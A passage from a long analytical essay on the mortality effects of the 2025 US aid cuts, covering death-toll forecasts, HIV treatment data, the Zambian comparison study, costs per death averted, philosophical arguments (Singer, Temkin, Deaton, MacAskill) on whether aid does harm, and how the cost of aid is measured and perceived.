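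The evidence that aid lowered death rates is much stronger than the evidence on how much it lowered them. AIDS deaths in sub-Saharan Africa fell from about 2.2 million in 2003 to 390,000 two decades later, according to CIDRAP's *PEPFAR funding cuts will lead to up to 74,000 excess HIV deaths*, while the number of people on treatment rose from nearly zero to about 21 million. The drugs' effect on the virus is not in dispute. *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* compares the countries where PEPFAR was most active with similar countries where it was not. Death rates from all causes fell faster in the PEPFAR countries, by an average of 0.25 deaths per 1,000 people a year, until the two groups met at 8.4 per 1,000 in 2020. Countries with unusually high death rates have more room to improve, so this comparison may overstate the programme's effect.

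### The forecast of 14 million

The number politicians quote most often is a forecast from the same study. In July 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said that Elon Musk had "possibly sentenced to death" 4.5 million children. The study projects 14.1 million deaths at all ages up to 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

Cavalcanti and colleagues used the effects they had estimated for the past to simulate two futures. In one, USAID's funding stayed at its 2023 level until 2030. In the other, which they call a worst case, it fell by 83 percent in 2025 and to zero from 2026 onwards. The second future had about 1.8 million more deaths in 2025 and 2.4 to 2.5 million more in each later year.

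The cuts so far have been smaller than the forecast assumed. A later analysis by the Center for Global Development found that payments administered by USAID fell by 23 percent in fiscal 2025, and new commitments by 43 percent. Congress has also continued to fund health and humanitarian aid. If deaths moved in proportion to payments, the forecast of 1.8 million for 2025 would fall to about 490,000. This correction is rough, since the model works in bands and a fiscal year is not a calendar year, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the size of the cuts it assumes.

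Researchers from the same institutions published a second study in February 2026, this time of aid from all donors. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports that the study covered 93 countries with 6.3 billion people and linked high levels of aid to 23 percent lower mortality. The headline's 23 million deaths come from a severe scenario. The milder scenario, in which aid falls by 11 percent a year, has 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030.

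Brown calls this an unlabelled retreat, with some justification. An 11 percent fall each year from 2025, if it compounds, removes about a third of all aid over six years, or roughly twice what USAID used to supply. The second forecast therefore implies about a third as many deaths per dollar withdrawn. Some difference is reasonable, because aid from all donors includes loans for roads and the cost of housing refugees in Europe, while USAID spent a larger share of its money on health, but it is hard to say whether a threefold difference is.

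Davide Rasella, a co-author of the Lancet study, defends its forecasts by saying that independent groups have reached similar results and are "all speaking of several" million deaths (Devex, *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*). But those groups, like the Lancet study, project deaths from past experience and from assumptions about how much aid will disappear, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds. Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University who runs one of the other projections, told The College Fix that the study's estimate for the past is "quite robust" but that its projections "carry greater uncertainty" (*NYU professor challenges 'patently absurd' claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*).

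### Working from the money

A simpler method starts with the budget. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development use the formula

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut.

In June 2025 Kenny and Sandefur estimated that the cancellations Rubio had announced could cause 500,000 to 700,000 more deaths a year. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur 2025) repeated the calculation that December with figures for the whole fiscal year. It assumed that health aid saves a life for every $3,457 and humanitarian and food aid saves one for every $17,837. American health payments were $3.1 billion lower in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 lives lost. Humanitarian payments were $1.9 billion lower, which implies another 109,000.

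| Measure of the fall in 2025 | Lives lost, compared with 2023 | Lives lost, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | 510,000 | 1,010,000 |
| New commitments | 670,000 | 1,600,000 |

The range of 500,000 to 1,000,000 comes entirely from the choice of comparison year. Health spending was unusually high in 2024, so a government that returns to its 2023 level may have cut little that it had long provided. The larger figures in the bottom row describe deaths that would follow if commitments stayed that low, so they are better read as a warning than as a count for 2025.

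Kenny and Sandefur acknowledge that their estimates are gross rather than net, and that they use an average cost per life although officials tried to protect the most urgent treatment. Antiretroviral drugs, which hold HIV in check, made up only 16 percent of the cost of Uganda's HIV programme in 2022, so a donor can cut a third of the budget and keep patients on their pills, at least for a time. Other factors could make the estimates too low. Some of the money still going out paid for closing USAID down, which might cost as much as 6 billion dollars, and a cancelled contract can wreck a supply chain in ways that spending figures don't capture.

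The Center for Global Development has since largely abandoned its figure of a million deaths in 2025. With fuller data on spending and treatment, it concluded that deaths in fiscal 2025 were "likely to be much lower" than its earlier forecast implied, though possibly not in places that depended on emergency relief.

Nichols's Impact Counter, an online dashboard that began in February 2025, projects deaths from patient numbers instead of budgets. She takes the number of people a programme served and applies what doctors know about people who lose that treatment. The Boston Globe's *BU researcher warns of 367,000 deaths from halted USAID programs* (2025) reports that the dashboard covered 42 percent of USAID's former budget and showed 332,553 deaths by 26 June 2025, two-thirds of them children. By 30 July 2026 it showed 781,343. Although these totals are given to the last digit, they are projections,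 and nobody has counted the actual deaths.

### What happened when the money stopped

In May 2025 Rubio told Congress, "No children are dying on my watch." He has also said that nobody died because of the cuts and called the projections fake. Musk wrote in June 2026 that deaths in Africa had gone down.

Rubio's claim is about every case, so a single death refutes it. Michigan Public's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) describes a boy, Abdullahi, who had an asthma attack. His family rushed him to a clinic, but the drugs were no longer free and they couldn't afford them, and he died. His father is sure he would have lived if USAID had still been supplying the medicine. Kenny and Sandefur also cite reports of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps, and from malaria in northern Cameroon. Cases like these show that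 deaths occurred but can't establish the total number.

The best numbers are for HIV treatment. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* reports that the number of people on PEPFAR-supported treatment fell in 31 of 53 countries after January 2025, by 3.7 million in total. In Lesotho it fell by more than half. The numbers then recovered almost everywhere, and PEPFAR ended the fiscal year supporting 20.5 million people, only 100,000 fewer than the year before. The think tank expects far fewer HIV deaths than the 200,000 a year it had predicted from spending. In July 2025 the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works with health ministries, suggested 30,000 deaths over five years.

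South Africa accounted for 2.9 million of the 3.7 million people. allAfrica's *SA's ARV Programme Growth Stalls, but the Worst-Case Fears Remain Unfulfilled* reports that 6.18 million South Africans were on treatment in 2025, up from 6.14 million, according to Thembisa, the country's leading HIV model. As in the clinic example, most of the 2.9 million evidently continued treatment with somebody else paying, or were still in care but missing from the American records. Harford's *The many tragedies of ending US aid* (2025) cites a Center for Global Development estimate that American aid was saving nearly 200,000 South African lives a year from HIV. It adds that an upper-middle-income country ought to be able to buy its own drugs, which South Africa largely did.

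The latest estimates from South Africa do not prove that the cuts killed nobody, although people sometimes cite the country as proof. Spotlight's *SA's ARV programme hardly grew in 2025, according to latest estimates* (2026) explains that the figures contradict the worst projection, in which AIDS deaths rose by 38 percent between 2025 and 2028. But the figures are modelled estimates of treatment, not deaths, and the health department data behind them stop in August 2025. The number of people on treatment grew by 40,000, the smallest increase in about twenty years, although growth had been slowing before the cuts. In June 2026 the State Department announced that it would end all HIV aid to South Africa by early 2027, according to Think Global Health's *United States Pulls Funding for South Africa, Threatening HIV Defenses*.

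Other countries had less money of their own to replace lost aid. Nigeria's legislature quickly added 200 million dollars for health, which was exceptional for a country at its income level, but the country may have lost about 500 million in American health aid. Worldwide, HIV funding fell much less than the American share of it. Kapila's *The HIV deaths nobody can count*, written after the international AIDS conference of July 2026, reports that donor funding dropped by 25 percent in 2025 but total funding by only 6 percent, because poorer countries already paid for most of their HIV care and raised their spending.

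Testing did not recover as treatment did. PEPFAR supported tests for 67 million people in 2025, down from 84 million, and found 1.3 million infections, down from 1.7 million. The Herald's *US figures suggest HIV aid was maintained* (2026) reports that testing in the last quarter was still a fifth lower than a year earlier. Enrolment of new patients in East African clinics fell by 59 percent during the funding pause, according to UCSF's *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (2026), while volunteers kept existing patients on treatment. People who don't know they are infected don't start treatment, and they tend to die years later, when few people will link their deaths to a budget decision in 2025.

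### The Zambian comparison

The first study to measure deaths comes from Zambia. Dean Karlan, USAID's chief economist until he resigned in February 2025, led it with other researchers and Zambian health officials. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) describes the design. PEPFAR paid for HIV clinics across Zambia, but USAID ran the programme in some provinces and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran it in others. The freeze shut down USAID's side for several months and the CDC's for a week or two, so the CDC provinces give an idea of what would have happened in the USAID provinces without the long interruption.

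The effects appeared in the order a doctor would expect. In the first three months, HIV tests fell by 173,000, or 22 percent, and the number of people starting preventive drugs fell from 26,200 to 14,800. From November 2025 to April 2026, 14 percent more pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and tuberculosis cases rose by 21 percent. Deaths among people receiving HIV treatment began to rise 10 to 15 months after the freeze, and were 26 percent higher in the USAID provinces a year after the cuts.

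NPR gives the toll as 625 people, first calling these "additional" deaths, citing the researchers, and later writing as if 625 were the total number of patients who died. If the 625 are additional, about 2,400 patients would have died even without the freeze. If they are the total, the freeze caused only about 130 of the deaths. The first reading is more likely because NPR attributes it to the researchers. They think the true toll is higher, which makes sense because a clinic's records easily miss a patient who stopped coming and died at home.

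The gap between the provinces may understate the effect of the freeze, because the CDC's clinics also suffered. *Effects of Stop-Work Orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes* examined 165 CDC-funded clinics, 48 of them in Zambia, that were under orders to stop work from 24 January to 11 February 2025. But the gap may also overstate the effect, because the two groups of provinces differed beforehand. The Pulitzer Center reported that the CDC had been passing money directly to provincial governments, one of which had almost full control of its HIV response by 2024, and that more patients stayed on treatment as a result. Some provinces may therefore have already been doing better, or been better able to cope with any shock. The State Department replied that the study has not been peer reviewed, and pointed to 1.52 billion dollars of health aid planned for Zambia.

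Nichols thinks the result shows that her own estimate, 180,000 deaths in the first year from cuts to HIV aid in more than 50 countries, was too low. The result is weak evidence for that, because it covers only some provinces of Zambia, one of the places where treatment fell most sharply. The evidence on HIV alone is compatible with anything from tens of thousands of deaths to roughly 180,000.

The delay before deaths rose is perhaps the most useful finding, because it weakens most of the early evidence that the aid freeze did no harm. Brown, for example, points out that Egypt recorded fewer deaths in May 2025 than in May 2024, but that was only four months after the freeze. Egypt was also a poor test because USAID spent about 200 million dollars there in 2024, less than two dollars for each of its more than 100 million people. The Lancet study treats countries at that level as receiving no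 significant aid.

Official estimates of AIDS deaths won't soon settle whether the aid cuts killed people. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that 570,000 people died in 2025, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000. As Kapila explains, this figure also comes from a model that already assumes how many people die when treatment stops, so it can't independently show that the cuts killed anyone. Clinics that had been treating almost 442,000 people have also stopped reporting.

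### What it costs to prevent a death

A government deciding what to fund needs to know how much it costs each programme to prevent a death. The Center for Global Development has published estimates for the main American programmes and, in a separate analysis, for nutrition.

| Programme | Dollars per death averted |
|---|---|
| Treating malnourished children | 1,600–4,300 |
| Tuberculosis | 2,150 |
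| HIV | 3,883 |
| Malaria | 4,826 |
| Childhood vaccines, through the alliance Gavi | 5,617 |
| Humanitarian and food aid | 5,576 or 17,837 |

Kenny and Sandefur call their figures "ballpark estimates", and their two costs for humanitarian aid, in the last row, differ by a factor of more than three. The lower one comes from a table on the budget proposed for 2026 and the higher one from their December update. The cost per death prevented is hard to estimate for emergency relief because researchers can rarely keep a comparison group during a war. All the figures count deaths that others would have prevented anyway, so the cost per additional death prevented is higher.

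Malaria prevention has unusually good evidence because researchers have run randomised trials of insecticide-treated bed nets. A Cochrane review by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) combined five trials in Africa in which some communities received nets and others did not. In the communities with nets, 17 percent fewer children died from any cause, or about 5.6 fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected. Researchers could estimate what would have happened without the nets from the comparison communities, so they didn't need a model of the world's death rate.

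In the trials, protecting 1,000 children for a year prevented 5.6 deaths. At that rate, a programme that spends 27 dollars a year on each child prevents a death for about 4,800 dollars, the figure for malaria in the table. Nets cost much less than 27 dollars a year per child. But the trials took place when many more African children were dying, mosquitoes have since become more resistant to the insecticide, and some nets go to adults, who are less likely to die of malaria. Each of these raises the cost per death prevented today. Even with generous allowance for them, a cost of a few thousand dollars is believable.

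For HIV, estimates differ more. Scott Alexander's figures for PEPFAR work out at 24,000 dollars per life saved, six times the cost in the table. As in the clinic example, part of the difference may be between counting the patients who depend on a programme and counting those who would die if it ended and others stepped in. Even at 24,000 dollars, HIV treatment prevents deaths far more cheaply than most of what rich governments buy to keep their own citizens safe.

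### Averages for the whole budget

Most government aid does not go to programs like bed nets. In fiscal 2024 USAID paid out 32.5 billion dollars, including about 8.5 billion for health and 8.0 billion for humanitarian relief. The other half went to support for governments' finances (5.4 billion), administration, farming, schools, courts and other purposes. At Kenny and Sandefur's average costs per life saved, the health and humanitarian spending would save about 2.9 million lives a year. Dividing USAID's total spending by that number gives roughly 11,000 dollars per life saved, three times the average for health aid alone.

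The Lancet study implies a lower cost per death prevented. By its own account USAID spent an average of about 30 billion dollars a year over the period, including on roads and election monitoring, so with 91.8 million deaths prevented, each cost around 7,000 dollars to prevent. Cavalcanti and colleagues attribute their higher total to the indirect effects of schools, clean water and better incomes. Those effects are real, and the Center for Global Development also accepts that educated mothers lose fewer children and says that its own count leaves out water and sanitation. But the indirect effects would have to be very large for the average dollar of the whole budget to prevent half as many deaths as a dollar spent on health, and nobody has measured them well enough to show that they are that large.

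For all donors together, the cost per death averted must be higher still, since official aid also includes housing refugees in donor countries and large loans to Ukraine. This average is a poor guide to any particular decision because it combines spending as different as port projects and tuberculosis drugs, which have to be judged separately.

A government that wanted to save money at the loss of as few lives as possible would therefore first cut the half of its aid budget that does little to prevent deaths directly. In fiscal 2025 USAID's payments for HIV fell by 34 percent and its humanitarian payments by 27 percent, while its support for governments' finances fell by 3 percent. Health and humanitarian relief had made up half of USAID's payments the year before, but they accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in its total payments.

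## Whether aid does harm that outweighs the rescue

The passer-by who pulls the child out of the pond makes nobody else worse off, but aid can do harm because it arrives in places where other people are already working, governing and sometimes fighting. A new clinic may hire its nurses from the hospital down the road, and drivers delivering grain may have to pay a toll to a militia. Consequentialists must subtract such harms from the good that aid does. Non-consequentialists have to consider them too, since the minimum duty of rescue covers only help that a donor can give without wronging anybody.

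In *Being Good in a World of Need*, the American philosopher Larry Temkin describes several ways aid might do harm. He has supported aid, helping to launch two university chapters of Giving What We Can, and he acknowledges that he offers no empirical evidence for his worries. Each worry needs its own evidence, because an agency could draw staff away from a hospital without making the government any less answerable to its people.

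### Hiring away scarce staff

Temkin's worry about staff applies even without corruption. Agencies want capable, honest people and can pay them more than a poor state can, so teachers and engineers may leave public jobs, sometimes to work as drivers or clerks. Nobody counts the lessons lost when a teacher leaves, though the agency can count its own successes. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) cites pay figures from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a new civil servant earned about 78 dollars a month and low-skilled United Nations staff, such as cleaners, earned 1,164.

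Their own study, the best test of what follows, covers 127 very poor Ugandan villages. In 2010 a large foreign charity entered some of them, chosen at random. Its workers visited homes with babies or pregnant women, offering advice and basic medicines. Unpaid government volunteers already did this work in 73 of the villages. When the charity entered a village with a volunteer, it hired that person about 40 percent of the time. Across all the villages that began with a volunteer, the charity's arrival cut the share of households receiving any care from a health worker by 23 percent.

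| Village before the charity arrived | Whom the charity hired | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer | A new worker | 84 fewer |
| Government volunteer | A second person | 39 fewer |
| Government volunteer | The volunteer | 64 more |

The charity paid its workers commission on goods such as soap but nothing for health visits. They spent roughly three to five hours a week on free health services, whereas government volunteers elsewhere in Uganda reported about ten. Where there had been no volunteer, the harm was to schools instead. The chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5 percentage points, from 89 percent, probably because the charity gave teachers part-time work.

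Only the first row of the table rests on random assignment. The other two compare villages according to whom the charity hired, and those villages may have differed in other ways. Taken at face value, the gains and losses in villages that already had a volunteer nearly cancel out, since 60 percent of them had 39 fewer deaths and 40 percent had 64 more. Villages without a volunteer gained a great deal. So the programme probably saved infants overall, but some infants probably died who would have lived without it. The published version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), concludes that the charity tended to replace the government's worker where skilled people were scarce and to add to the service elsewhere.

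Larger health programmes also attract staff from the public sector. *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique* (Sherr, Mussa and colleagues, 2012) traced 723 Mozambican doctors who qualified between 1980 and 2006. By 2010 a quarter had left the public sector. Of the 113 who had left but stayed in the country, two-thirds worked for non-governmental organisations, more than a third had held senior public posts, and 58 percent worked for bodies that relied mainly on PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme. *Rapid Scale-Up of Antiretroviral Treatment in Ethiopia* reports that the number of public doctors there fell from 1,613 to 1,037 between 2003 and 2007. But the government was also training more than 17,000 community health workers, and clinics detected about as many cases of tuberculosis as before.

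These figures show that doctors moved, but they don't show that patients died as a result. Gaumer, Crown and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*, looked for damage to other services by comparing 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none. Vaccination against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose by 7 to 9 percentage points more in the PEPFAR countries, and deaths of children under five fell by 21 to 27 more per 1,000 births. The effect on deaths is suspiciously large. The fall was about 20 per 1,000 even in the countries that received the least PEPFAR money per head, as big as in those that received a middling amount, so something else was probably improving in them too. An earlier study had linked HIV funding in sub-Saharan Africa to fewer childhood vaccinations. Still, vaccination in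 the PEPFAR countries did not fall behind over 14 years, as it should have if PEPFAR had widely stripped other services of staff.

### Foreign priorities

Donors choose what to pay for, and a government that depends on them has reason to please them before its own people. In Uganda, Collier writes, American evangelicals persuaded USAID to make the national AIDS campaign promote abstinence, and gay rights campaigners later persuaded donors to threaten to suspend aid over a law restricting gay people's rights. Collier distrusts such conditions whatever their aim, because people who comply under pressure tend not to change their minds.

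One worry is that aid lets donors make decisions that recipients should make. This harm is hard to measure in deaths, and the worry is weakest for rescue. A patient who wants HIV drugs loses no control over her life when a foreigner pays for them, though her government might have preferred to spend the money on roads. The worry is stronger when donors tell a country how to run its schools.

### Taxes and accountability

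The economist Angus Deaton makes the broadest case that aid does harm. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he argues that poor countries need governments that respond to their people, and that taxation helps to produce them because taxpayers expect something in return. A government with enough aid can do without its people's taxes, and therefore without their approval. It can also leave foreigners to run clinics and schools, then blame them when the services fail. Aid may build good roads and dams, Deaton writes, but it "compromises institutions, it contaminates local politics, and it undermines democracy". He concludes that people who send aid to the worst-governed countries are probably doing more harm than good.

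Collier applies a similar argument to primary schools. Even a poor state can afford to run them, and if donors didn't pay for them, the government would have to raise taxes and answer for how it spent the money. The argument does not count against aid for health care or big infrastructure projects, which the poorest governments often could not afford anyway.

The evidence is much thinner than the theory. Deaton relies largely on comparisons between countries, which show no clear benefit to economic growth from aid. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill replies that such comparisons involve only about 80 countries, and that donors may give a country more aid because it is doing badly. He thinks a reasonable person could conclude either that aid raises growth modestly or that the data can't settle the question. The economists Sam Jones and Finn Tarp tested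 the political claim more directly in 2016 and found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions.

Deaton's mechanism also requires aid to be large relative to taxes. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 low- and middle-income countries, where aid that passed through the government averaged under 3 percent of national output. Uganda, which is poorer than most of these countries, collected about 14 percent of its output in taxes. Aid has been far larger in a few very dependent states, and Deaton may well be right about them.

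Picchio (2023), in *Being Good in a World of Need, Larry S. Temkin*, a review of the book Temkin developed from his article, suggests asking when Deaton is right instead of whether he is. Picchio points out that Deaton is mainly concerned with official aid and with growth. The focus on official aid makes Deaton's criticism less applicable to private charities, but not to a finance minister, whose aid is all official. The focus on growth does help the minister's case, because Deaton makes an exception for health. Singer, replying to Deaton in *Boston Review*, notes that Deaton himself had called the case for using aid to fight AIDS and smallpox a strong one.

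### Freeing the government's own money

If a donor pays for a country's clinics, the health ministry can spend its own money on something else. Economists call this fungibility. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) discusses an influential estimate that each extra dollar of health aid to governments between 1995 and 2006 reduced their own health spending by at least 43 cents.

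Federspiel and Borghi found a smaller effect for 2005 to 2019. When health aid through the government rose by 1 percent, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 percent the following year. At the average levels in their data, that is about 16 cents for each extra dollar of aid. The gap between the estimates may be narrower than it looks, because in their model the effect builds up and would approach 50 cents over many years. But the result is fragile, and it disappeared when they measured spending per person. They found no such effect for health aid that bypassed the government.

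When a government moves money out of its health budget, the shift need not do harm. The money may go to water pipes or to presidential security. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a systematic review from December 2025, reports that the few studies of this question found that health did not suffer. The main consequence of the shift is that a donor's money saves fewer lives than the treatment it pays for would suggest, as with the South African patients whose own government was able to treat them.

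### Food, armed groups and stolen money

In a war, armed groups can take a share of the aid that passes through territory they control. United Nations monitors estimated in 2010 that up to half of the food aid sent to Somalia was diverted. Most of the diverted food went to contractors, transporters and local aid staff, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of all the food aid went to the armed group in control of the area. The World Food Programme disputed the estimate. Losing half the food would double the cost of each death prevented, though the rescue might still be cheap. Food that goes to an armed group is worse than wasted, because it may prolong the fighting that made people hungry.

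It is uncertain how often aid does more harm than good. In 2014 the economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian reported that American food aid made civil wars in recipient countries more common and longer. Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett later argued that the result came from trends that happened to coincide.

Officials also steal some aid. In 2020 the economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers found that when the World Bank paid money to very aid-dependent countries, deposits from those countries in offshore bank accounts rose by an amount equal to about 7.5 percent of the aid. That is a substantial theft, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the money.

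### Which kinds of aid are most exposed

The table gives a rough judgment of how far each harm applies to three kinds of aid.

| Kind of aid | Draws staff from public services | Replaces the government's spending | Enriches armed groups or officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and vaccines | Often, if separate organisations deliver them | Partly, if they pass through the ministry | Less than food or cash |
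| Emergency food | Little | Little, if the state was not feeding people | A serious risk in wars |
| Money for a government's budget | Little | Almost by design | Depends on how honest the government is |

Every way of delivering health aid has problems. Working through the ministry keeps nurses in public clinics but lets the ministry cut its own contribution. Working through charities makes such cuts harder but may draw away the ministry's best staff. Budget support is the most open to Deaton's criticism and has the weakest link to saving any particular life, so the duty of rescue seldom supports it.

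### Weighing the harm

MacAskill's main reply to Temkin is that we can't tell whether aid's possible harms outweigh its benefits until someone estimates how large and how likely those harms are. Almost anything we do might hurt someone. Buying goods from a foreign company that operates in a poor country could also draw staff from other jobs or help to pay a bribe, but few people think this obliges us to stop trading. He contrasts the unmeasured harms that worry Temkin with the randomised trials of bed nets. Aid also paid for about a third of the campaign against smallpox, which by his count has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980.

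Temkin makes a subtler argument, based on what he calls an Each-We Dilemma. In his example, Uhuru can save a drowning child from severe brain damage only by diving into a reservoir at once, with her watch on. Its battery will leak a trace of poison into water that a million people drink. The tiny harms may add up to more than the child's injury, but it seems right to dive because no single drinker will notice. If 30,000 rescuers do the same, they may poison the water badly enough to do more harm than good. Similarly, each donation might save someone and weaken a government imperceptibly, but all the donations together might ruin it.

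MacAskill answers that if one gift does more good than harm overall, a million such gifts will too, unless the harms grow faster than the number of gifts. He knows of no evidence that they do. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, also think that Temkin's argument relies on more controversial assumptions about impartiality than it seems to. The dilemma is much less puzzling for a large government than for a private donor, whose gift is one unnoticeable contribution among millions. The United States can ask directly what its billions do to a country's institutions, although it still has to consider what other donors are doing.

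Donors can also reduce many of the harms:

- They can match local pay more closely and hire from outside the public service. In Lesotho, charities recruited retired nurses as mentors.
- Deserranno and colleagues recommend keeping records of where governments and charities work, so that a charity can go first to villages without a health worker. They also advise against commission that rewards selling soap over visiting babies.
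- Some funds require the recipient government to contribute. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* quotes one donor that asks for at least 25 percent of what it provides, though some Senegalese officials believed that donor money still led the government to spend less on health.
- Organisations that distribute bed nets can return months later to check that families are using them.

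Deaton might say that better design only prolongs a bad arrangement, and that governments will take responsibility once the money stops. Temkin himself resists this conclusion. Withholding aid will not undo the unresponsive governments these countries already have, so the immediate choice is whether people living under them get help or suffer without it. Those governments might improve later if aid stopped, but nobody can guarantee it. Staff who have left the public sector may not return either. Of 135 Mozambican doctors working outside it in 2008, only three had gone back by 2010. Even a donor who accepts that aid created dependence therefore has a reason to hand over gradually.

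But if Deaton were right about the numbers, and letting people die now would spare far more people later, a consequentialist would have to support ending aid. Temkin says many of us would still refuse, because a decent person does not sacrifice the people in front of her for a better future. In this case, common-sense morality supports aid more strongly than consequentialism does.

### When a donor cannot tell

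The philosopher David Schmidtz compares two cases in *Islands in a Sea of Obligation*. In Accident, you come across a crash and know that one victim will die unless you stop to help, which will cost you a hundred dollars. In Famine, you receive a letter asking for a hundred dollars and know that one person will die unless you send it. Schmidtz asks whether a duty to help in Accident implies a duty to help in Famine. One obstacle he considers is that we may not know whether intervening will do more harm than good.

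The same problem can arise at the crash, where moving an injured driver might paralyse him. A sensible passer-by who fears this still helps by keeping him warm where he is and calling an ambulance. Her uncertainty changes how she ought to help before it removes her duty to help. A government has even less excuse for doing nothing, since it can pay for trials, count the staff who leave public hospitals and try a different method. Finding out whether aid does harm usually costs little compared with the programme itself.

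How much harm an aid programme may risk depends on one's moral view. A consequentialist would go ahead with any programme expected to prevent more deaths than it causes, however small the difference. Most other people want a wider margin, because they think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, but they still accept some risk. We let ambulances speed, knowing that one will occasionally hit a pedestrian, partly because each of us is safer in a town that has them. A health programme can be defended in the same way if the families who bear its risks also stand to gain from it. In Uganda, that defence works for villages that had no health worker, but not for those that already had one, where the expected gain was about zero. A charity that knew this ought to have gone elsewhere or hired a second person.

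A doctor can say fairly confidently what will happen to an HIV patient without drugs, but nobody can say whether treating her will make her government less accountable in 20 years, or by how much. Counting the two outcomes as equally likely would let any speculative harm cancel any rescue. The case for aid weakens when the harm is better documented than the benefit, as when a militia is known to be selling the food or a ministry has a record of stealing. A donor who can find no other way to reach the hungry may then stop that shipment without failing in the duty. MacAskill adds that the funds could still do good elsewhere, so giving up on one route does not entitle a government to keep the money.

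## When the cost counts as small

The rescuer in Singer's example can easily judge what saving a drowning child costs him, because he only gets his clothes muddy. A government spends other people's money on thousands of things at once, so a minister has to decide how to measure the cost of saving lives abroad before she can call it small.

Aid is usually measured as a share of national income, which allows comparison between countries of different sizes. In domestic debates, politicians more often quote aid's share of the government's budget, which is always larger because governments spend only part of what a country earns. The 47.3 billion dollars of aid that American agencies paid out in fiscal 2025 was about 0.7 percent of federal spending but about 0.15 percent of the economy. Budget shares are also a poor way to compare donors, because a central government that leaves schools and policing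 to its provinces has a smaller budget, so the same aid takes up more of it.

Aid is easier to picture as an amount per resident. The table shows the official aid per resident that the five largest donors gave in 2025, and how much each saved per resident by giving less than in 2024. Figures are rounded.

| Donor | Share of national income | Aid per resident | Saved per resident since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
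| Germany | 0.6% | $350 | $75 |
| United Kingdom | 0.4% | $250 | $30 |
| France | 0.4% | $210 | $25 |
| Japan | 0.4% | $130 | $8 |
| United States | 0.1% | $85 | $110 |

Britain and Japan gave similar shares of their income, but Britain gave almost twice as much per resident because its average income in dollars is higher. The largest aid cut saved the average American about nine dollars a month. That average doesn't show who pays. Nine dollars a month matters little to most taxpayers but does matter to a family behind on its rent, so whether the cost is small depends partly on how the government raises the money.

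Every principle of rescue depends on what the rescuer would sacrifice, which for a government is what the money would otherwise have bought. Singer used this measure when he compared Britain's aid to the Bengal refugees with its spending on Concorde. When Congress cancelled 7.9 billion dollars for diplomacy and aid in 2025, it did not assign the money to anything else, so the main alternative was slightly less borrowing in a year when the federal deficit was about 1.8 trillion dollars. At 4 percent interest, borrowing that much less saves about 320 million dollars a year, or roughly a dollar per American.

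The alternative use of Germany's aid money is harder to identify. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution so that defence spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts against its borrowing limit, but it still cut aid that year. Rearmament alone therefore does not explain the cut, although Germany's other spending remained subject to the limit.

The first two measures are stand-ins for this one. They work if the money would otherwise be spent on something ordinary. Giving up two dollars per American is a small sacrifice if the money would have bought cups of coffee, but a serious one if the same 700 million dollars would have paid for a vaccine that saved thousands of lives at home.

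### What people think aid costs

Many voters believe that aid takes up a large part of the budget. In an early 2025 poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, respondents estimated on average that foreign aid made up 26 percent of federal spending. At first, 58 percent said the country spent too much on aid, but only 34 percent said so after learning that the real share was about 1 percent.

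The American political scientist Martin Gilens had tested the effect more strictly in an experiment published in 2001. He gave some people, chosen at random, the correct figure and told them that aid had been falling. They were 17 percentage points less likely to want cuts than people who got no information. Because he supplied both facts together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from learning the size of the budget.

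British people make a similar mistake. In a 2013 survey by Ipsos MORI, 26 percent named foreign aid as one of the two or three things the government spent the most on. More people chose it than chose pensions, which cost nearly ten times as much.

A 2010 American poll asked people what share of the federal budget went to foreign aid and what share should. The median guess was 25 percent and the median preference was 10 percent, about ten times the real figure. Someone who believes the share is 25 percent and wants a big cut may well settle on 10 without having thought about what it would buy, so the poll doesn't show that Americans want to increase aid tenfold.

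The KFF result distinguishes two objections that sound the same. People who drop their complaint when they learn the figure were objecting to the cost. The third of the public who still think 1 percent is too much must have some other reason, such as a belief that the money does no good or that officials should not spend it on foreigners at all. More evidence of how little aid costs won't answer their objection.

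### Aid or defence in Britain

On 25 February 2025 Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the country would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 and use the money to raise defence spending to 2.5 percent of GDP. The transfer is worth a little over £6 billion a year, or about £90 per resident.

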